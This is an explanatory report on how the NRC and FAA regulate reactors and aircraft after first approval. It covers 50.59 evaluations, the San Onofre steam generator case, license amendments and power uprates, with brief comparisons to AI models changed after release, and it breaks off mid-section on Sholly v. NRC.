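# How reactors, aircraft and AI models are regulated when they change after approval

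## What an approval fixes, and the three ways it comes to be changed

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a nuclear power reactor may run, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design is fit to fly. Each decision follows a long technical review, but what the agency approves will change afterward. A reactor can run for 60 years with one license renewal, and a successful airliner design can stay in production for decades. Over that time, owners replace equipment, engineers discover unforeseen faults, and metal ages. Both agencies therefore also regulate changes, defects and renewals after the first approval.

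Judging a change requires a record of what the agency originally approved. The two industries keep very different records.

### The reactor: one plant, one license

An operating license is the NRC's permission to run one reactor at one site, so two reactors that stand side by side have separate licenses. The NRC's *Power Reactor Operating Licenses and Technical Specifications* (2010), a list the agency has kept updating, has separate entries for Arkansas Unit 1 and Arkansas Unit 2, with different license numbers and last revision dates three weeks apart in the summer of 2025.

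The license is mostly a list of conditions. The NRC's license for one Florida Power & Light reactor limits the core to 3,020 megawatts of heat and requires the company to follow a set of technical specifications "as revised through Amendment No. 256". That number gives some idea of how often a license can be amended after approval, but it doesn't measure how much the plant has changed, because amendments range from corrections of wording to large increases in power.

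Technical specifications are the operating rules that a plant's staff work under from day to day. The rule that governs them is eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). They work in layers:

- **Safety limits** are bounds on important physical quantities, set to protect the barriers that hold the radioactive material in. If the reactor crosses one, the licensee must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees.
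- **Safety system settings** are the points at which automatic protection acts. The licensee must choose them so that the protection corrects the problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit.
- **Limiting conditions for operation** are the least that the plant's equipment must be able to do for the reactor to run. If a required pump fails, for example, the operators must take a remedy that the specifications permit, or shut down.

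The remaining items cover testing and inspection, design features such as materials and geometry, and the way the operating organization manages itself.

These limits come from a much larger document, the safety analysis report. In it the company describes the plant and calculates how it would behave in a range of faults and accidents. A limit on a temperature or pressure therefore rests on calculations that hold only for the plant the report describes.

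Technical specifications are part of the license, so the licensee cannot change them unless the NRC first approves a license amendment. The licensee can change much of what the safety analysis report describes on its own authority, provided that a written test called a 50.59 evaluation shows that the change does not need prior NRC approval. Where a license designates no technical specifications, the rule treats the entire safety analysis report as technical specifications, which would make every change to the plant as described there subject to prior approval. Part 53 of the NRC's rules, an alternative route to a license with its own safety criteria, also requires technical specifications, according to its text in the eCFR.

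The license, its specifications and the safety analysis report do not contain everything the plant has to comply with. The NRC calls the full set of obligations the "current licensing basis", or licensing basis for short. eCFR's *§ 54.3 Definitions* defines it as the NRC requirements that apply to a specific plant, together with the licensee's written commitments on how it will meet them, if those commitments are on the official record and in effect. It includes regulations, orders, exemptions, license conditions and the design information in the latest safety analysis report. The commitments include those the company made in letters to the NRC, for example in reply to a bulletin about a fault at another company's reactor.

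No single document contains all this. An engineer who wants to know what the NRC has accepted at a 40-year-old plant may have to read a good deal of old correspondence. The definition also covers every modification of a commitment over the life of the license, so each new change is judged against a baseline that already includes the previous ones.

### The aircraft: a design, then each airplane

The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate, and approves individual machines afterwards. Under eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (Part 21 of the aviation rules), the applicant submits the design with the test reports and computations needed to show that it meets the airworthiness standards. The FAA must then find that the design meets them, or that something else about the design makes up for any shortfall with an equivalent level of safety. For an aircraft,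 the FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category.

The central part of the certificate is the "type design". It consists of drawings and specifications, information on the dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes that determine structural strength, and airworthiness limitations, such as the intervals at which mechanics must inspect or replace certain parts. The type design must contain enough data for the FAA to judge later airplanes of the same type by comparison. The certificate also includes operating limitations, a data sheet and the list of regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance.

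Those regulations are usually the ones in effect on the day the manufacturer applied for the type certificate. When the FAA wants an old design to meet a newer standard, it generally has to write a rule that applies to designs it has already approved. The Florida reactor license, by contrast, is expressly subject to NRC rules and orders "now or hereafter in effect".

Each airplane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, describe it as verification that the individual aircraft matches the approved design and is in safe operating condition. Between approving a design and certifying individual airplanes, the FAA also issues a production certificate, accepting that the manufacturer can build to the approved design. One type certificate may cover thousands of airplanes, so a single design error can be present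 in thousands of them by the time someone notices it.

### Who has to act

A reactor's licensee runs the plant, keeps the safety analysis report, applies for amendments and carries out repairs, so the NRC writes to the licensee when it wants something done.

Aviation divides the work, and the company responsible for the design is called the design approval holder. This is usually the manufacturer, but the FAA's *Continued Operational Safety* page also applies the term to companies that hold approvals for replacement parts or certain standard equipment, and to those that hold a supplemental type certificate, which approves a major change to an existing design. If an airline buys a modification from a specialist firm to add a new satellite antenna to its jets, each of those jets then has at least two design approval holders. A manufacturer can also transfer its type certificate to another company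 after notifying the FAA.

Design approval holders have continuing duties. They must report certain kinds of failure to the FAA within 24 hours, counted from when the company itself determines that a reportable failure has occurred. They must also supply maintenance instructions, and any changes to those instructions, to the people who need them. If the FAA issues an airworthiness directive (a binding rule to correct an unsafe condition), the type certificate holder must, on request, develop any design change needed to correct the condition. It must then give the data to every operator of the product, according to the FAA's *Design Approval Holders Obligations* page.

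The manufacturer, however, does not maintain the airplanes. eCFR's *§ 91.403 General* makes the owner or operator of an aircraft "primarily responsible" for keeping it airworthy, which includes complying with airworthiness directives. A correction therefore needs both the company with the engineering data and the company with the airplane, which are usually different.

This arrangement can leave an operator with a legal deadline it cannot meet alone, and it has failed in practice. According to FAA (2005), when a safety problem called for a general rule, the agency used to write the rule for operators and rely on design approval holders to provide the necessary data voluntarily. The agency thought this had generally worked. But in the program to reinforce flight deck doors, the FAA reported, most operators had substantially less than the year it had expected them to need to modify their fleets.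 In another program, to convert cargo compartments to a class with better fire protection, one type certificate holder did not develop the modifications in time for operators to comply. Several holders of supplemental type certificates gave too little technical support, and some of the modification parts kept failing. The FAA was arguing for binding design approval holders directly, so it had reason to pick bad examples, and it did not say how many programs went smoothly.

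The FAA had already imposed duties on design approval holders for one hazard, fuel tank ignition. In 2001 it ordered them to review the fuel tank systems of large turbine-powered airliners for possible ignition sources and to develop any design changes the review showed to be necessary. Type certificate holders had until December 2002, and firms whose modifications affected the tanks had six months longer. According to the eCFR, design approval holders have had to comply since December 10, 2007 with Part 26, a standing set of continued-airworthiness requirements for transport airplanes.

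### Three occasions for change

Change after approval begins when the holder wants to alter something, someone finds a defect, or the approved period runs out. Each agency has its own legal instruments for these three cases.

| Occasion | Reactor | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The holder wants a change | License amendment, unless a 50.59 evaluation shows that the licensee may proceed without one | Amended or supplemental type certificate for a major change; a simpler approval for a minor one |
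| A defect comes to light | Repair under the existing license; where the NRC wants more, an order or other new requirement (a backfit) | Airworthiness directive |
| The approved period runs out | Renewed license | None for the design, because a type certificate has no expiry date |

The three ways of changing an approval differ in who has to make the case. A company that wants a change must show that the altered plant or airplane will still meet the requirements. Florida Power & Light's license limits its reactor to 3,020 megawatts, so the company would have to apply to run it at higher power, whatever its own calculations showed. Such applications are routine enough that the NRC publishes them in batches, as in *Monthly Notice; Applications and Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses and Combined Licenses* (2023).

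When a defect prompts the change, more of the burden falls on the agency. The holder already has its approval and may be content to carry on, so someone in government has to conclude that the approved condition is no longer good enough. In aviation, the first sign may be an accident, a badly made part that passed inspection or something unusual that a mechanic finds during maintenance. The National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* (2022) lists all three as possible triggers for a formal risk calculation. The fix often requires the kind of change in the first row of the table. An airworthiness directive may depend on a new design for a part, which the manufacturer must submit for approval like any other change.

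The two systems differ most in how approvals expire. NRC's *§ 50.51 Continuation of license* sets a fixed term of at most 40 years for a reactor license. Under NRC's *§ 54.31 Issuance of a renewed license*, a renewal can add up to 20 years beyond the old expiry date, and the NRC has confirmed that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor its own rules limit how many times a plant may renew. In July, the NRC proposed longer renewal terms as part of a broad overhaul of reactor licensing (NRC, 2026). That overhaul was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a narrower rule on the use of government test data as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the same executive order.

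An ordinary type certificate, by contrast, stays in effect until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. An individual airplane's standard airworthiness certificate has no fixed term either. Under eCFR's *§ 21.181 Duration*, it lasts as long as the airplane stays on the US register and its maintenance and alterations follow the rules.

Aviation deals with age part by part instead. If an aircraft's maintenance instructions set mandatory replacement times and inspection intervals, nobody may fly it unless the operator has met them or an FAA-approved alternative. A landing gear component can therefore reach the end of its permitted life on an airplane whose certificates have no end date. Aviation has no set date by which the holder of an old design must ask the agency to let it continue.

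AI models raise the same questions, but outside a few fields such as medical devices, most never receive a formal approval. Officials therefore have no type design or licensing basis to measure an alteration against, and there is no approved period to run out. Developers still alter their models repeatedly after release, and other companies alter them too, often by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to change how it behaves. Defects are also found after release, sometimes in a model that other companies have already copied and changed. Somebody then has to decide who must correct them and whether an altered model needs a new assessment.

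## Deciding whether a reactor change needs a license amendment

Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations sets the conditions under which a reactor's owner may make a change without a license amendment. The owner's engineers decide whether a change meets them, and NRC inspectors later check a sample of those decisions.

The NRC (1999) set the present conditions in a rule. To apply them, engineers use NEI 96-07, a guide by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The NRC endorsed the guide in 2000. The NRC's manual for inspectors, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), draws on both the rule and the guide.

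### From a proposed change to the eight criteria

An engineer first checks whether 50.59 applies to the change. A change to the technical specifications always needs an amendment, so the engineer doesn't need to work through the criteria. Changes to the security plan or the emergency plan have their own rules. Maintenance that returns the plant to its designed condition also falls outside 50.59, but if a temporary alteration is likely to stay in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power, the owner should review it under 50.59.

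The next step is screening, in which the engineer looks for any adverse effect on a function that the safety analysis report describes, on the way operators control that function, or on the calculations showing that it will work. The size of the effect doesn't matter at this stage, so even a slight loss of pump capacity "screens in" for a full evaluation, as does a change with both good and bad effects. Some effects are indirect, and an engineer who only searches the report for the name of the changed part can miss them. For example, the report may never mention a pump's bearings, but new bearings could reduce the flow that the report specifies.

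A change that screens in needs a 50.59 evaluation. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner must obtain an amendment if the change would do any one of eight things:

1. Make an accident that the safety analysis report covers more than minimally more frequent.
2. Make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to fail.
3. Increase the consequences of an accident in the report by more than a minimal amount.
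4. Increase the consequences of an equipment failure in the report by more than a minimal amount.
5. Make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover.
6. Make possible an equipment failure with a result that the report does not cover.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel.
8. Depart from a calculation method that the report uses to establish the design or show that the plant is safe.

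The last criterion has two exceptions. The owner may adjust part of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", and may switch to another method if the NRC has approved it for the intended use.

A change has to pass each test separately. If it makes an accident more frequent but less harmful, the reduced harm does not offset the higher frequency. For the same reason, the owner cannot justify a change just by showing that the plant's overall risk of core damage stays the same.

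### What counts as minimal

Engineers mostly use judgment to decide whether an increase in accident frequency or equipment failure is "minimal." An increase in accident frequency is more than minimal only if engineers can discern it and attribute it to the change, or if it moves the accident into a higher frequency class, for example from events that nobody expects in the plant's lifetime to events that will probably happen once. For equipment, the decision depends mainly on whether the original design requirements still hold. A change that raises the stress in a pipe above the engineering code's limit, for example, is more than minimal.

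The NRC gives numerical limits for increases in consequences, which here means radiation dose. The increase may be no more than 10 percent of the gap between the dose the owner currently calculates and the regulatory limit. The new dose must also stay within a lower guideline value that NRC reviewers use for that kind of accident.

Suppose the calculated dose to the thyroid from a fuel handling accident is 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and a change to the plant would raise it to 70 rem. The limit is 300 rem, so the gap is 250 rem and the permitted increase is 25 rem. The increase of 20 rem is within that amount, and the new dose is below the guideline value of 75 rem, so the owner can proceed. The table compares this change with two from the manual that fail.

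| Accident | Dose before and after | Regulatory limit | Permitted increase | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling accident, dose at the site boundary | 50 to 70 rem | 300 rem | 25 rem | No amendment |
| The same accident at a plant with a lower starting dose | 25 to 65 rem | 300 rem | 27.5 rem | Amendment |
| Loss of coolant, dose to control room operators | 4 to 4.5 rem | 5 rem | 0.1 rem | Amendment |

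The second plant needs an amendment even though its final dose is lower than the first plant's, because the test measures the increase in dose. Some plants are already licensed with a dose above the guideline value. For these plants, the NRC tolerates an increase of about 0.1 rem, which it regards as within the error of the calculation.

In 1999 the NRC's own advisory committee found that the 10 percent figure lacked sufficient justification, although agency staff and industry agreed on it. The committee also asked for more explanation of how incremental changes would be managed. Each change starts from the latest calculated dose, so seven increases of the full 10 percent would use up just over half of the original gap. The guideline value often stops cumulative increases earlier. In the fuel handling example, a single full increase from 50 rem reaches the guideline value of 75 rem.

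The limits on barriers have no such allowance. An owner needs an amendment to alter one of these limits, even to make it stricter.

### Replacing a pump, and replacing a controller with software

Suppose a pump that supplies emergency cooling water wears out. If the owner buys a new one from the same vendor with the same design, materials and manufacturing process, engineers call the replacement "like-for-like". It counts as maintenance, and 50.59 does not apply. If the vendor no longer makes that model, an engineer compares the substitute with the original. If the substitute does everything the safety analysis report requires, the change "screens out", meaning the owner can install the pump without a full evaluation.

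A weaker pump would screen in but might still not need an amendment. The NRC gives the example of a plant whose report lists a flow of 700 gallons of water a minute to the steam generators. Tests show that the old pumps now deliver only 500. The owner repeats the safety analysis with the same methods, finds that 500 is enough to stay within every limit, and changes the figure in the report without needing an amendment.

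A reactor owner can need NRC approval to change a single number in an earthquake calculation, even if the plant itself stays the same. For example, an owner might want to assume that pipes damp vibration by 2 percent instead of 0.5 percent, which lowers the stresses the calculation predicts. The owner needs approval unless the NRC has already approved a method that uses the higher figure. The NRC requires this because a more generous method would allow later changes that the old method would have ruled out.

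Digital controls are harder to judge. Suppose a cooling system has two trains, meaning two separate sets of equipment that can each do the whole job. The owner wants to replace the analog controller in each train with a digital one, and both new controllers would run the same software. Each may be more reliable than the one it replaces. But a software error would be present in both trains, and the same conditions could trigger it in both at once, whereas analog parts usually fail one at a time.

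The change screens in because it could have an adverse effect, and two of the criteria matter most. On the likelihood of failure, the NRC generally accepts replacing one type of component with another if the existing analysis covers any new ways of failing. It does not accept a change that breaks a specific commitment to redundancy, diversity or separation. Shared software could therefore require an amendment if the owner has committed to keeping the two trains independent.

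The other difficult question is whether a failure could have a new result. If the safety analysis report covers only the loss of one train, losing both is a new result and the owner needs an amendment. The result is not new if the report already shows that the plant can cope without the whole system. The answer can depend on whether the engineer looks at the controller, the train or the system. When the NRC wrote the 1999 rule, it agreed that engineers should use the plant's existing analysis of failures and their effects, but noted that some changes would need a new analysis. Installing identical software in both trains seems likely to be one of them.

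The owner could also change the plan, for instance by using different controllers in the two trains. NEI 96-07 expressly allows an owner to redesign a change so that it no longer needs NRC approval.

### What the NRC sees

The owner must write down why each change does not need an amendment. It keeps records of plant changes until the license ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. According to the eCFR, it must send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation at least every 24 months, so new equipment may have been running for well over a year before the owner reports it.

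Inspectors can ask for the full evaluations, but they review only a sample they choose. They look for anything the owner left out, such as an indirect effect on other equipment or an unacknowledged change of method. One NRC branch chief said the work is typically finished or under way in the plant before the agency starts looking, according to *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (2014), a set of extracts from an investigation by the agency's own Inspector General. A former regional official told the same investigators that the guidance for inspecting a steam generator replacement allowed 350 hours, of which only about 60 went to the design, including the 50.59 review.

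### The steam generators at San Onofre

The investigation concerned San Onofre, a California plant operated by Southern California Edison. Edison replaced the steam generators in the plant's two working reactors as part of a $670 million overhaul, according to KPBS. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of narrow tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. The tube walls keep the reactor's radioactive water out of the steam that drives the turbine.

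Edison concluded from its 50.59 evaluation that the new generators themselves did not need an amendment. It sought NRC approval only for related changes to the technical specifications for tube inspection, tube repair and peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation in 2009 and found no problem with it. Unit 2 returned to power in April 2010 and Unit 3 in February 2011.

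On January 31, 2012, a steam generator tube in San Onofre Unit 3 began to leak, and the operators shut the reactor down. The NRC staff's own account, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), puts the dose to a member of the public at about 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. The tube wear was more worrying. After less than a year of operation, more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn significantly from rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. Two tubes in Unit 2 had similar wear.

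The cause was a kind of vibration called fluid-elastic instability. When steam and water flow past a tube fast enough, the tube's movement disturbs the flow in a way that makes the tube move more. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which built the generators, had miscalculated the flow conditions around the U-shaped bends at the top of the tubes. The bars meant to hold the tubes still did not grip firmly enough to stop them from swinging in the plane of the bend. Designers at the time assumed that preventing sideways vibration would prevent this in-plane kind too. According to Dapas and colleagues, in-plane vibration of this kind had never been seen before in a nuclear steam generator.

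Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days. The NRC was still considering the plan when Edison announced on June 7, 2013, that it would close both reactors permanently.

Three official bodies had something to say about amendments at San Onofre, but they were not all answering the same question.

An NRC team inspected the plant in March 2012. In NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), the team concluded that Edison had appropriately reviewed the major design changes under 50.59, based on how the safety analysis report described the old generators. The team did not decide whether Edison had properly handled a change in the method for calculating stresses. Inspectors later found that Edison had treated a switch from one computer program to another as only an adjustment, without checking whether the NRC had approved the new program for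 that use. They recorded a minor violation and saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have required approval.

The environmental group Friends of the Earth asked for a hearing on the restart. In May 2013, the licensing board, a panel that hears disputes over NRC licenses, found that the NRC's process for deciding whether San Onofre could restart amounted to a license amendment, which would have given the public a right to request a hearing. The board did not rule on whether Edison should have sought an amendment before installing the generators. After Edison closed the plant, the NRC's commissioners vacated the ruling because the dispute no longer had practical effect.

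In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), investigators examined whether the replacement had needed an amendment and whether the amendment review would have revealed the problem. According to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*, they found "no assurance" that the NRC had been right in 2009 to accept that no amendment was needed. That is not the same as finding that Edison needed one. Investigators also identified at least 14 calculation methods that Edison had changed without mentioning them in its screening. The inspector who reviewed that screening in 2009 had joined the inspection straight from college, and it was about his second inspection of this kind.

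### Would an amendment review have found the fault?

NRC officials disagreed about this. One senior regional official told the Inspector General that a review would probably have missed the fault, because the agency might have accepted the output of the owner's model. Dapas and colleagues also argued that 50.59 had no bearing on the fault. An owner is supposed to verify a design before starting the 50.59 process, and the NRC cited Edison for failing to do so. An owner that trusts a faulty calculation will use the wrong numbers to answer the eight questions, even if it answers honestly.

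But a reviewer could have asked useful questions without finding the modeling error. The region's former administrator pointed out in *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* that the design allowed the mixture around the tubes to be up to 95 percent steam by volume, when no other plant exceeded 90 percent. He thought a reviewer would have noticed such an outlier. After the leak, an NRC researcher ran an independent model of the generators and found inconsistencies with Edison's model. So the agency could find signs of trouble, although it is not clear that it would have run such a model for a routine amendment.

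These officials were speaking with hindsight, and in 2009 neither the industry nor the NRC had a standard for this type of vibration. An amendment review would have improved the NRC's chance of catching the fault, but the chance probably still wouldn't have been very good.

The case also shows that a vague safety analysis report can make an amendment less likely, because changes are measured against the report. One inspector explained that some methods used for the original generators were not in Edison's report for San Onofre, so Edison could not have departed from them. The report contained little detail about the generators, partly because vendors treat their design criteria as trade secrets. The NRC had reviewed updates to it only twice in 11 years.

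The former regional administrator wanted the NRC to exclude some major components from 50.59. That rule would be simple to apply, like the computing thresholds in some AI laws, but it would require license amendments for many safe replacements. About 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under 50.59, and a former head of the NRC's reactor office said the agency had not had a problem with them. A rule based on size would also miss small changes with large effects, such as using identical software in two redundant safety trains.

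The novelty of a change might be a better trigger for a license amendment than its size. None of the eight criteria directly covers whether anyone has run a similar design before. Dapas and colleagues decided that the rule was adequate, but they planned guidance to help staff recognize steam generators outside the range of successful experience and examine them in more detail. San Onofre's generators would apparently have qualified for that closer review.

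Leaving the first decision to the owner is easier to defend. Owners know their plants better than the NRC does, and the agency could not review every change in advance without a much larger staff. But owners have a reason to avoid an amendment, which brings delay and possibly a public hearing. The arrangement therefore depends on inspectors who have the time and experience to challenge a poor evaluation. After San Onofre, the NRC promised more training but did not increase the standard inspection hours.

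### The changes proposed in 2026

In July 2026, the NRC proposed a licensing overhaul that would make two changes to 50.59. The eight criteria in 50.59 were still in force at that time. The agency was aiming for a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

The first change would let owners use calculations of overall risk, including the estimated frequency of core damage, to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They would also have to consider safety margins and backup protections. The NRC refused to allow this in 1999, on the grounds that 50.59 deals with the accidents a plant is designed to withstand, while the risk figures include more severe ones. It thought combining the two would require more fundamental changes to the rule.

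In June the NRC endorsed another, narrower industry method, NEI 22-05, as an acceptable substitute for the 50.59 criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. It appears to be meant mainly for plants whose licensing basis already relies on risk calculations.

Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that the second proposed change would let owners make some changes to their calculation methods without the NRC review now required, provided they had an acceptable program for testing their models and measuring the uncertainty in them. The NRC argues that the present rule can force an owner to seek an amendment just for adopting a better tool.

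That complaint is reasonable, but the proposed rule would make the quality of these programs much more important, because the NRC would examine fewer individual models itself and rely more on checks like the ones Edison made of Mitsubishi. Edison had found weaknesses in Mitsubishi's design control as early as 2004. It imposed extra oversight, audited the company repeatedly, and lifted the restrictions in 2006 after concluding that the company had improved, but the faulty flow model still went into the finished design.

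## Applying for a license amendment and having it reviewed

Most license amendments are small. An owner might want more time between tests of a valve, or a different temperature limit in the technical specifications. A few, such as a large increase in a reactor's power, affect most of the plant. The NRC uses the same basic procedure for all of them, but some need far more engineering review than others.

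### From the application to the amendment

On February 26, 2026, the owner of the Perry plant in Ohio applied to change how the plant's license sets limits on pressure and temperature. Operators must keep the reactor vessel within these limits while it heats up or cools down, because steel under pressure cracks more easily when it is cold. Perry's technical specifications gave the limits as a set of curves. The owner wanted to move the curves into a separate report and leave only a reference to it in the specifications.

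Section 50.90 of the NRC's regulations requires an applicant to describe the changes fully and, as far as applicable, to follow the form of an original license application. A typical application contains the license pages marked with the proposed changes, an engineering justification and any new calculations. The applicant must also analyze whether the change involves significant hazards, which affects when a public hearing can take place. Section 50.91, as published on FindLaw, requires the applicant to send the application and this analysis to the state where the plant is located.

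NRC staff first do an acceptance review to check that the application contains enough information for a proper review. If it doesn't, they can ask for more or decline to start the full review. The NRC measures its review times from the end of this check, so an owner that files a poor application can lose weeks that aren't counted in the agency's figures.

The NRC then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. It usually groups routine applications in a list with amendments it has just issued. One such list, NRC (2026), covers April 24 to May 7.

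Specialists in fields such as fuel, materials and electrical systems review the application. If they need more information to reach a conclusion, they send the owner "requests for additional information". The owner's answers go on the official record, and any commitments in them can become part of the plant's licensing basis. Perry's owner supplemented its application on May 5.

Finally, the staff write a safety evaluation that sets out the applicable requirements, the owner's case and the reasons for accepting it. Under eCFR's *Issuance of amendment*, the NRC applies the same considerations as for an original license, as far as they are relevant. Perry's owner received Amendment No. 208, with replacement pages for the license and a copy of the safety evaluation. In general, the NRC lets an owner update a separate report of this kind without another amendment, as long as the owner calculates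 the new curves by an approved method, so this amendment lets Perry's owner avoid several later ones.

The amendment number also allows a rough estimate of the national total. Perry has averaged about five amendments a year since it received its operating license in 1986. If all 95 operating reactors did the same, the NRC would issue nearly 500 a year. The true figure could differ a good deal, because the pace varies from plant to plant and over time. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* shows that the agency also completed 304 requests that were not amendments, such as exemptions from its rules, for operating reactors in the 12 months to June 2026.

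For most amendments at operating reactors, the NRC's target is now 12 months from acceptance to the final safety evaluation. It adopted this target in May 2025, and reviews it had accepted before then could take up to 24 months. For requests other than amendments, the NRC reported that it met its general targets 100 percent of the time from April to June 2026. But that figure counts as on time one review that took more than 12 months, because the older limit still applied to it. The agency met the schedules it had given individual owners in only 81.6 percent of cases.

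The owner pays for the review. In fiscal 2025, the NRC billed companies $213.4 million for services to them individually, including amendment reviews. Since October 1, 2026, it has capped the fee for each type of review that ends in a safety evaluation. The caps make it easier for owners to budget, but the NRC may have to cover costs above the cap when a review is harder than expected.

### Approving one change for many plants

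Many owners want the same amendment. Suppose the owners of 30 plants with similar emergency pumps each want their technical specifications to allow more time to repair a failed pump. If the NRC reviewed each application from scratch, its staff would work through the same argument 30 times.

To avoid this, an industry group called the Technical Specifications Task Force drafts a standard version of the change. The NRC reviews it once and publishes a model safety evaluation. An owner that wants the change then applies for its own amendment, confirms that the model evaluation applies to its plant and explains any differences, so reviewers can concentrate on those. The NRC aims to finish the review in seven months if the owner uses the NRC's streamlined process, compared with 12 months for other changes the task force has drafted.

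Each plant still needs its own amendment, and reviewing each one separately lets staff check for differences that affect safety. Two plants with the same model of pump may have different backup equipment, so a repair time that is safe at one could be too long at the other. The method saves the most work where plants are alike, but a mistake in the model evaluation could affect all of them.

### Raising a reactor's power

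An owner that wants more electricity from the same reactor usually needs an amendment called a power uprate. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that the NRC expects 31 uprate applications through 2032, 12 of them from one company, Constellation.

The NRC divides uprates into three classes. The percentages are approximate, because the real limit depends on the plant.

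| Class | Usual increase | Where the extra power comes from | Review target in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Less than 2 percent | More precise measurement of the reactor's power | 6 months |
| Stretch | Up to about 7 percent | Spare capacity in the existing design | 9 months |
| Extended | Up to about 20 percent | Major changes to equipment such as turbines and pumps | 12 months |

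The smallest class of power increases comes from measuring a reactor's power more accurately. Operators cannot measure a core's heat output exactly, so accident calculations have traditionally assumed that the reactor is running at 102 percent of its licensed power. For a reactor licensed at 3,000 megawatts, that is 3,060 megawatts. If the owner installs a better flow meter and cuts the possible error to 0.3 percent, it could run the reactor at 3,050 megawatts. The true power would then be no higher than about 3,059 megawatts, which the existing accident calculations would still cover.

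Florida Power & Light's 3,020-megawatt limit comes from a much larger uprate, at St. Lucie Unit 1. The reactor started with a limit of 2,560 megawatts in 1976. A stretch uprate raised it to 2,700 in 1981, and an extended uprate raised it to 3,020 in 2012, so the reactor may now produce 18 percent more heat than when it opened. The 2012 increase was 11.9 percent, which combined 10 percent from changes to the plant with about 1.7 percent from better measurement. The company applied for it in November 2010 and received approval in July 2012, after about 20 months, whereas the current target would give the staff 12 months.

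An increase of that size requires the owner to repeat much of the plant's safety analysis. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, roughly in proportion to the reactor's power before shutdown. Emergency cooling at St. Lucie therefore has to remove about 12 percent more heat. The core also contains more short-lived radioactive material, which raises the calculated dose from an accident. The owner has to recalculate the peak pressure in the containment building, the load on electrical equipment, the wear on pipes, the aging of the reactor vessel and the time operators have to respond to a fault. The owner then raises the power in stages and runs tests at each one.

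Some effects of the higher flow are hard to predict. In 2002, within months of an uprate of nearly 18 percent at Quad Cities Unit 2 in Illinois, part of the steam dryer broke loose. The dryer removes water droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. It isn't a safety system, but loose metal could damage or block safety equipment. NRC reviewers have since asked owners for much more detailed analyses of dryer vibration.

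The industry wants to narrow the reviews. NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* proposes that some boiling water reactors be exempt from analyzing whether fuel pellets could break up and escape through burst cladding in an accident. To qualify, a plant would have to stay below 122 percent of its original power, keep its existing type of fuel and stay within a limit on how long the fuel remains in use. The paper also reports that NRC staff expect the agency's advisory committee to review few uprates other than the first ones and those with unusual features. That would speed up reviews but remove a second group of experts from most of them.

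### The no significant hazards test

People whom an amendment could affect may ask the NRC for a hearing. Whether the amendment can take effect before that hearing depends on a finding of no significant hazards consideration. Under eCFR, the NRC may make this finding if running the plant with the amendment would not:

1. Significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident that the plant's analysis already covers.
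2. Create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident.
3. Significantly reduce a margin of safety.

These questions resemble the criteria in 50.59, but the threshold is higher, so an increase that is more than minimal may still not be significant. An owner could argue, for example, that the rise in control room dose from 4 to 4.5 rem isn't a significant hazard, because the dose stays below the regulatory limit.

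The finding also doesn't determine whether the NRC should approve the change. Staff could find that an amendment involves no significant hazards and still reject it because the owner's calculations are poor.

Duke Energy needed routine license amendments to replace the pressure and temperature limits for all three reactors at its Oconee plant in South Carolina, because the limits were in the plant's technical specifications. Neutrons from the core slowly make a reactor vessel more brittle, so owners have to revise these limits as the vessel ages. The new limits are valid for 72 years of operation at full power, equivalent to 80 calendar years at an average of 90 percent power.

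For a change like this, an owner can answer the three questions briefly. The vessel is no more likely to break, because the new curves allow for the more brittle steel. The plant has no new equipment that could cause a different accident. The margin against cracking stays the same, because the owner calculates the curves to the same standard. All three answers depend on a correct estimate of how brittle the steel has become, so the technical review has to check that estimate.

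The NRC published the Oconee proposal in January 2026. It accepted comments until February 26 and hearing requests until March 30, according to PolicyRisk. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks* (2026) reports that the agency had issued the amendments by June 23.

### Why an amendment can come before its hearing

The present arrangement began with the cleanup after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1980, the NRC allowed the damaged reactor's operator to release radioactive krypton gas from the containment building. Steven Sholly and other local residents had asked for a hearing, but the NRC went ahead without one, on the grounds that the release involved no significant hazards.

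In *Sholly v. NRC*, a federal appeals court ruled in November 1980 that the agency had to hold a requested hearing before an amendment took effect, even if the agency found that the amendment posed no significant hazards. The operator had already finished releasing the gas in July.

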